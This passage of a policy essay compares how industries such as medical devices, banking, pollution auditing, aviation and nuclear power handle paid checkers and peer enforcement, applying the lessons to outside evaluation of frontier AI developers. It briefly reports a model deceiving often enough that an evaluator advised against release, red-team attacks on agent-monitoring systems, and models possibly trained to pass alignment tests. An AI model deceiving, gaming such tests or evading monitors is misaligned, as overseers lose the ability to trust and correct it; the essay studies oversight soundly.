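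A developer could accept similar limits on a hosted AI model, for instance by stopping it from running code on other companies' systems while the rest of the service continues. But a freeway has clear boundaries, and a car can detect when it is on one, whereas a model cannot reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher's question about a virus from one asked by someone planning an attack. Many of a model's failures also have no witnesses. A regulator would need an agreed list of permitted uses to start from, and no authority has approved one for a general-purpose model.

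California regulates self-driving cars as products in a particular use, along with the companies that operate them. The safety case has to cover the software, but neither of the two state agencies involved licenses the car's neural networks separately.

### Agreeing changes to medical devices in advance

Waymo can rewrite its software every few weeks, whereas makers of medical devices traditionally had to go back to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any significant change. The FDA reviews most higher-risk devices before they go on sale. Repeated reviews suit a hip implant, but they are a burden for diagnostic software that could improve each time its maker retrains it on new scans. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The maker can then carry out the changes described in the plan without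 a new application.

Under the guidance that the FDA finalised for AI devices in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how the maker will release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

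Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and wants to retrain it to work with two more makes of scanner. The plan might require the new version to detect at least 94% of strokes in scans it has never seen, and to do no worse than the old version in any age group. The company can release a version that passes to hospitals straight away, and keeps the records, but it cannot use the plan to release one that detects only 93%. If the company wants the software to look for tumours too, it needs a new application, because the plan cannot change what the device is for.

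The main advantage is that the company and the regulator agree on the pass mark before either knows the result. Disputes like the one over OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex are less likely because the FDA reads the plan first and can insist on clearer wording.

The method works only for changes that the maker can describe and test in advance. This seriously limits its use for frontier AI, because developers often discover what a new model can do after they have trained it. A plan could still set the tests and pass marks for each new version, even if nobody could list the abilities that version would have. A device maker that builds on another company's language model has the same problem. An update to the model may change the device in ways its maker never planned, so the maker has to keep using the old version or test every new one.

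The FDA regulates products, and it generally decides whether one is a medical device based on its maker's intended use. Software sold to detect strokes therefore needs a review, while a general chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims may not, even if thousands of people ask it about their symptoms.

### Banks and the models they use

Bank supervisors regulate the bank that uses a model, regardless of who built it. They have done so for many years, because a bank can lose a great deal of money if it misjudges how many borrowers will default. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as *Model Risk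 Management* (2026).

Under the guidance, a bank should normally validate a model, or check that it works as expected, before first using it. Validators examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The bank keeps monitoring the model as customers and markets change. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 3.5% did, the bank might have to adjust or rebuild it. The people who challenge a model need enough expertise and independence to criticise it, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The checks should be more rigorous for models that affect large portfolios or important decisions.

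A bank that buys a model is still responsible for validating it. The seller may refuse to reveal its code or training data, but the bank should find out how the model works, test it and keep checking its results. Large customers therefore have a reason to demand evidence from suppliers whom the regulator may not supervise directly. If twenty banks buy the same model, each may repeat the same tests without being able to examine its internals.

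The guidance also "does not set forth enforceable standards", and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The guidance does not require an American bank to get its supervisor's approval before using a new model, whereas Waymo needs permission from California's DMV before it can put a driverless car on the road there.

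The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because, according to a footnote, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Its methods would be hard to apply to them, although their novelty would seem to be a reason for more guidance. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and its methods depend on comparing those estimates with real outcomes. A bank can eventually find out whether a borrower defaulted, but there is no single correct version of a letter to a customer, and an agent that handles a complaint may take a hundred small steps, any of which could be wrong.

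Banks still have general duties to manage the risks of these tools, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, and the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the details themselves. That criticism seems fair, since a bank that lets an AI agent move customers' money currently has less specific federal guidance on checking the agent than on checking a model that predicts mortgage defaults.

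## Whether a checker paid by the company can be trusted

American banks pay the people who validate their models, and each company that signed the White House accord will pay its own outside auditor. Supporters of industry funding argue that few people can test a frontier model well, and that AI companies can afford to hire them, while public agencies often can't. Critics reply that a checker who needs the company's business will find what the company wants. Both sides can be right, since a well-paid expert may know what is wrong with a model and still leave it out of the report.

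A good test would have the same auditors work both for clients that can dismiss them and for clients that can't, while someone else measures what they should have found. Comparing strict auditors with lenient ones is a weaker test, because careful companies may prefer strict auditors. If the critics are right, auditors will report more faults when the client has no power over them. If the fee mainly buys skill, their reports should be about equally accurate for both kinds of client. Economists ran a very similar test on factories in western India.

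### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that the state of Gujarat had used since 1996. Highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution, and each plant chose and paid its auditor. A plant could not use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these rules, auditors were evidently inventing some of their measurements. The average price of an audit was 24,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking the measurements, and plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200.

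The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Starting in 2009, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator left 240 plants under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
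3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%.

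Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that couldn't dismiss them. This is strong evidence for the critics, because each firm's skills were the same at both kinds of plant.

Average pollution from plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator seldom used its harshest penalties on plants slightly over a limit, but it threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly at plants that polluted enough to risk these penalties.

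The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but no group of auditors received the other changes without it. The pool also held money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a compulsory levy on industry like the fees that fund FINRA. A levy should work much the same way if a company can't reduce what it pays or choose who receives it.

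The regulator was persuaded to change its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The new rules require random assignment of auditors and, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a second check of their work.

### When honesty pays

A simple calculation shows why the changes probably needed one another. Suppose a plant is over the limit, and its auditor can either measure the pollution and report it or invent a clean reading. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it. The other amounts here are invented for illustration. A plant that can choose its auditor will drop an honest one, which costs the auditor 20,000 rupees in future profit. A re-check always exposes an invented reading, and the auditor then loses its certificate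 and 150,000 rupees of profit from other clients. Honesty pays when:

chance of a re-check × penalty > cost of doing the work + future profit at risk

| Arrangement | Gain from inventing a reading | Expected penalty | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses the auditor, 1% chance of a re-check | 46,000 rupees | 1,500 rupees | Inventing |
| Plant chooses the auditor, 20% chance | 46,000 rupees | 30,000 rupees | Inventing |
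| Random assignment, 1% chance | 26,000 rupees | 1,500 rupees | Inventing |
| Random assignment, 20% chance | 26,000 rupees | 30,000 rupees | Honesty |

With these numbers, neither random assignment nor frequent re-checks would be enough alone. A heavy penalty would do little without re-checks. If the chance of a re-check were 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 2.6 million rupees to deter even an auditor that the plant couldn't dismiss. The bonus in the real experiment was also too small to keep auditors honest by itself. The best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the worst-paid, but an auditor could save 26,000 rupees by not taking measurements. Auditors presumably also feared losing the work.

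### Credit ratings before 2008

Until about 1970, investors paid the American credit-rating agencies to judge how likely borrowers were to repay their debts. Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie reported in 2012 that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did between those dates, and that the gap disappeared once both agencies charged borrowers. A lack of information can hardly explain the gap, because both agencies were judging the same companies.

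The incentive became stronger with the mortgage securities of the 2000s. A few investment banks created most of them, and each could take its next deal to a rival agency. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues help separate the effect of payment from honest error. In one, the team that monitored existing ratings at a credit rating agency judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so the agency had better judgements available than the ones it sold. The other study compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business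 at stake.

But the agencies were also badly informed. Many of the mortgages were new types with little history, and the agencies' models gave too little weight to the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices. Several banks kept large amounts of the same securities and lost billions of dollars on them, which suggests that many people believed the ratings. Payment probably explains why the ratings were too generous, while poor data and models made the errors so large.

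Reformers changed how credit rating agencies are supervised more than how they are paid. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the main agencies to agree to upfront payment, so that their fees would depend less on giving a favorable rating. In 2010 Congress set up an office to oversee the agencies and told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new structured security, much like the random assignment in Gujarat. In the final law, Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea. The SEC never adopted it, so borrowers still choose and pay the agencies.

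### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, the checker may be an employee of the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but under a 2005 rule it began letting manufacturers select and manage them. Manufacturers paid their salaries under both systems.

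The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on data from a single sensor. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS before both crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019.

Boeing's employees had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA reported possible undue pressure. A House of Representatives committee later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Some employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

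The FAA's lack of information was at least as important. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not understand how much it had changed. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. Boeing's engineers also relied on a standard assumption that pilots would recognise this kind of failure and respond within seconds. An examiner with no ties to Boeing might well have made the same assumption.

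The FAA did not always act even when it had good information. After the first crash, its own analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the plane keep flying until after the second crash.

Congress dealt with both problems in December 2020. To address the lack of information, it required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each new employee who will act for it at a large manufacturer, and can fine companies that interfere with these employees' work. Manufacturers still pay the employees, but the FAA has regained some control over who does the checking, which is roughly what the random assignment of auditors achieved in Gujarat.

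### Who pays AI evaluators, and who lets them in

METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic, has avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models free of charge. It is funded mainly by donations and refuses them from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*, so philanthropy can support a substantial evaluator. It is much less certain that philanthropy can support enough evaluators for every developer. Donors can also have their own interests. METR thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought shares in Anthropic in 2024, though nothing suggests that this has affected its findings.

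Other evaluators may take money from the companies they test. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offered all its outside evaluators payment, free use of its models or both. It said that some declined and that payment never depended on the results. Its outside evaluators include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and began with philanthropic grants. OpenAI's rule against tying payment to results is useful, but an evaluator may still hope that OpenAI will hire it again.

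Company funding is a bigger problem when it is undisclosed. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract stopped it from disclosing OpenAI's role until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with an impressive score on the benchmark. The score may have been sound, but readers deserved to know about OpenAI's funding and access when they judged it.

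An evaluator that takes no fee still needs access, and companies can withhold it. METR (2026) reports that it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It could also run its own tests on the model for ten business days. METR would lose no income by displeasing Anthropic, but it might lose the access that makes its work valuable.

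Anthropic expects evaluators not to own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). This standard is sensible but hard to meet in full when the company supplies all the evidence. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is also using SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, which presumably charges for such work.

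So far there is little sign that METR has softened its findings to keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and question framing. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later. In 2025, Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived so often, and Anthropic published that advice when it released a later version. These cases count in the companies' favour, but Anthropic chose to allow the criticism, and a company under more pressure might not.

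Control over publication also varies, even when the evaluator and the company are the same. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked publication of the entire review.

| METR's work on Anthropic | What Anthropic could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
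| Review of a report on misalignment risks, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The company used none of its rights in October, when they were broadest. It used its narrower November rights heavily, probably because METR had seen far more that was worth hiding from competitors.

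### A conclusion without most of its evidence

The November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from 12 August to 29 October, using scores from unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

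Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. It was less definite in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

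METR's access let it correct a misleading impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would have left out the second finding.

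The redactions make the conclusion very hard for anyone else to check. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the team's judgement rested partly on evidence that readers cannot see. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that it also acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

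Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets and not helping other laboratories speed up. The second reason is serious, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But the company that benefits from secrecy also decides what to redact, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or the company.

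A second evaluator or a public authority could read the unredacted evidence and report whether it supports METR's conclusions, much as the colleges did with their re-checks in Gujarat. Without such a check, an evaluator that slanted its findings would probably not be caught, so even a severe penalty would do little to deter it.

### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

The colleges in Gujarat could take another sample from the same pipe and compare the numbers, but no instrument measures the risk that people will lose control of an AI system. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works for METR but was writing in a personal capacity, describes the science as nascent. She notes that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

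Two honest evaluators can study the same model and disagree about its risks. Paying auditors for accuracy worked in Gujarat because the re-checks used to judge their work were close to the truth. In AI evaluation, the same scheme could reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever does the re-check, and punish an evaluator who notices a danger that others have missed.

A reported weakness is much easier to verify than a report that finds none, because the company or a second tester can try the same attack and see whether it works. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, and a similar exercise at OpenAI in October 2026 also found some. An evaluator who finds no weaknesses may have been unlucky, unskilled or reluctant to criticise the company. Re-checks should therefore concentrate on favourable reports.

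Random assignment would also be less effective for frontier AI because there may be only a handful of developers and capable evaluators, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. A new evaluator would need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have much to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. For AI, an outside body could appoint an evaluator for perhaps three years at a fixed fee, and the company could not end the appointment early.

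None of this requires an agreed measure of danger, so the companies that signed the White House accord could adopt it now. Instead, each will choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution once an honest report could lead the regulator to cut off their electricity, but under the accord an honest report goes to the company's own board.

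## When competitors enforce rules on one another

A board may not act on an honest audit, because it also has profits to think about. Other companies in the industry might be less forgiving, because one company's accident can bring regulation and public anger on all of them. The American nuclear power, electricity and chemical industries each responded to a disaster of their own by having companies set rules for one another, with very different results.

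Even when one company's failures harm the whole industry, companies won't necessarily enforce rules on one another, because each would prefer the others to do the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists three resulting problems. Companies can benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding), the worst performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members may reduce their efforts once they have joined (moral hazard).

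### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards, but also told the industry to enforce standards of its own. That December, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), writes that utilities had operated in isolation until they recognised that unsafe ones threatened them all.

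The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, a team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks reviewing data the site had sent, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing the report. They also watched the plant's staff do simulator exercises.

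INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 has to explain it on the spot, and other utilities may offer to lend staff. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the sites with a 1. INPO keeps the grades secret, which probably makes plant staff more candid but prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

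Utilities have a financial reason, as well as the fear of embarrassment, to earn good grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can look at the grades and charges well-rated sites less. It would quickly consider withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO, though no utility had left by 2011. INPO also meets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

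INPO can hire good inspectors because it matches industry salaries. The utilities paid for its $99 million budget in 2010, each according to how many reactors it owned. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether this funding compromises INPO's impartiality.

The industry's record improved. INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor's output had risen from about 63% of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91%, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor, and workers' radiation exposure had dropped to a sixth of its earlier level. It is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and no comparable group of American reactors operated without INPO.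 Utilities also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since a stopped reactor earns nothing.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

According to the oil spill commission, INPO established its authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there from December 1984, and several top executives at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, eventually lost their jobs. But a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, which Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC on the company's behalf, suggests that INPO was much better at finding the problems than at stopping them.

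Pate's chronology begins with clear evidence of declining performance in December 1984. INPO came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant its lowest grade. It then made a follow-up visit, sent letters and met the chief executive privately. In late 1986 it raised the grade to 4. The plant was still running on 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered it to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The utility had hired General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. Those engineers told the NRC about the sleeping after they failed to get the utility's managers to act.

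About fifteen months passed between the worst possible grade and the shutdown, which took contractors and a regulator to bring about. INPO had more influence afterwards. An industry panel it had formed criticised the company for refusing to accept that head office was at fault as well as the operators. Pate took the same message to a committee of the company's board, and asked for his letter to go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The NRC also gave the company the largest civil penalty it had ever imposed on a utility (NRC, 1988).

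The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a much clearer failure. In March 2002 its owner, FirstEnergy, found that leaking boric acid had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole was four inches by five and six inches deep, reaching the thin stainless steel liner. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), GAO, Congress's auditor, called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

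NRC inspectors found evidence that the corrosion had been present since at least 1998. If INPO kept to its two-year schedule, its teams visited at least once while the hole was growing. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, writes that managers repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor. In a confidential report leaked to the *New York Times*, INPO blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that this could be a wider problem in the industry (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

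The regulator also failed, having let the plant postpone a shutdown for crack inspections. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports an official task force's conclusion that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on what they knew from other reactors. A government backstop adds less protection when the agency and the industry body overlook the same warning signs. High output, one of the figures INPO is proudest of, also doesn't help identify a plant that keeps running when it should stop.

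### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

Electricity companies share a physical network, so one company's mistake can cut off another's customers within minutes. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, the companies founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote rules for running the grid, but compliance was voluntary for almost forty years.

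On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines in Ohio had sagged into overgrown trees, while a software fault kept the alarms in the company's control room silent. A joint American and Canadian task force found that violations of NERC's voluntary rules had contributed directly to the blackout. Its first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory, with penalties for violations.

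Congress did so in 2005, and the first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007. The law divides the work between industry and government:

1. A team made up mostly of industry specialists drafts a standard.
2. Companies and other interested groups vote on it, and it normally needs a two-thirds majority, weighted so that no one part of the industry can dominate.
3. NERC's independent trustees adopt the standard and send it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to deal with a problem but can't write the standard itself.
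4. Regional bodies audit companies and propose fines. NERC reviews these, and FERC can overrule it.

The law allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the limit has since risen with inflation. In 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of cybersecurity standards. By comparison, California's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, however long the violation lasts.

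It is hard to say how much enforcement has improved reliability. The United States had no cascading blackout as large as 2003's in the next two decades, but such blackouts were already rare, so this is weak evidence. The companies now have a much stronger reason to trim trees near their lines. They also have a reason to spend time documenting the work, which may not prevent any blackouts.

NERC has been quick when FERC set a deadline and very slow when the industry could decide for itself. In April 2013, attackers shot and damaged transformers at a Californian substation. In March 2014, FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard within 90 days, and NERC did. FERC approved the standard that November. A standard for cold weather took much longer. After power plants froze in Texas in February 2011, federal and NERC staff recommended better protection, but the industry got only voluntary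 guidance. FERC approved the first mandatory requirements in August 2021, six months after another freeze had left millions of Texans without power and killed more than 200 people.

The 2014 standard took more than eight months from order to approval, which is fast for an electricity standard but far too slow for the quarterly revisions that Demis Hassabis wants for AI tests.

### Responsible Care

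In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

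The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any for this when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

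King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. Members of the association started out dirtier than similar non-members and improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this test could easily have missed an effect. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The association could therefore point to real progress, but its programme had apparently not sped up that progress among members.

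Members may differ from non-members in ways that make the programme look worse than it was. If companies that find it hard to reduce pollution are keener to join, for example, members will improve slowly even if the programme helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, partly addressed this by using information about a company's other plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, but wouldn't directly clean up its plant in Louisiana.

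The 2013 published version of their study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft found no average effect in most of its calculations and an increase of 7–9% in a few. The exact figure therefore deserves little confidence, but neither version found an average reduction.

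The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. This estimate also depends heavily on the method. Before any adjustment, members had more accidents than non-members, and when the researchers instead matched similar plants, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

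Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, offer a plausible explanation for the difference between accidents and pollution. An accident costs the company money through liability and insurance, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment that brings the company no profit. Pressure from other chief executives at regional meetings could prompt a company to do what was already in its interest, but was apparently too weak to make it spend money for the benefit of others.

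The association changed the programme after King and Lenox's findings. It told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had modernised its management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 all members needed certification by an independent body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members among 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010. Outside certification seems to achieve little by itself if a poor result has no serious consequences.

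### Why members enforce the rules

| Condition | Nuclear power | Electricity | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | 26 utilities in 2010 | More than 1,000 companies | About 130 in 1990 |
| Shared damage from one accident | Severe: Three Mile Island stopped the industry's growth for decades | Severe and physical: failures spread through the grid | Mostly to reputation |
| Visible performance | Detailed inspections, with grades shared among chief executives | Audits; the public notices large failures | Public emissions data, which the codes did not use as a pass mark |
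| Real sanctions | Dearer insurance or none; managers can lose their jobs | Large daily fines | Expulsion, unused by 2000 |
| Government backstop | The NRC can close a plant | FERC approves standards and can overrule fines | Ordinary environmental law, but no agency enforced the codes |

Three industries are too few to establish how much each condition matters, especially as nuclear power had all five. The electricity industry's example suggests that an industry body can cope with a large membership if the law provides the sanctions. King and Lenox also attribute INPO's success partly to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King adds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes evaluate their members clearly and impartially.

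A voluntary plan can also keep the government from stepping in as a backstop. American electricity companies opposed regulation of the toxic ash from burning coal and offered their own action plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency refrained from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The oil spill commission cites the case as a warning against relying on self-policing alone.

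### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, since only six companies signed the White House accord. But discipline is awkward in so small a group, because every inspector on loan would come from a direct rival, and expelling one of the six members would seriously weaken the body.

Competition is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an accident at one developer would cost each of its rivals $4 billion, through new restrictions and customers who give up on AI. A rival that also won $5 billion of business from the developer at fault would come out $1 billion ahead and have no financial reason to help prevent the accident. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s would have suffered the loss without the gain, because they had separate territories and regulators controlled their prices. Many American reactors have since begun to sell power in competitive markets, and INPO has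 survived, so competition doesn't rule out peer enforcement. But an AI company that reveals a better training method might lose customers to its rivals, a risk that a utility doesn't take when it teaches another how to maintain a pump.

In this respect, AI companies resemble oil companies more than nuclear operators. The oil spill commission expected oil companies to worry that inspections would expose proprietary technology to competitors and that cooperation could lead to antitrust claims. Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's findings suggests that AI companies would worry at least as much. The body could address this by letting rivals' staff inspect only how a company contains its agents, secures its weights and responds to incidents, while its own permanent staff examine anything that reveals how the company trained its models.

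Performance is also much harder to see in AI than in nuclear power. INPO can count automatic shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and nobody disputes what the numbers mean. An AI body could count how often an agent entered a system without permission or measure how long the company took to notice, and its inspectors could stage attacks to test the monitoring. These figures would be useful, but a company that missed incidents would score better unless the body looked for them itself. A dangerous fault can also grow for years while a plant keeps running, as one did at Davis-Besse.

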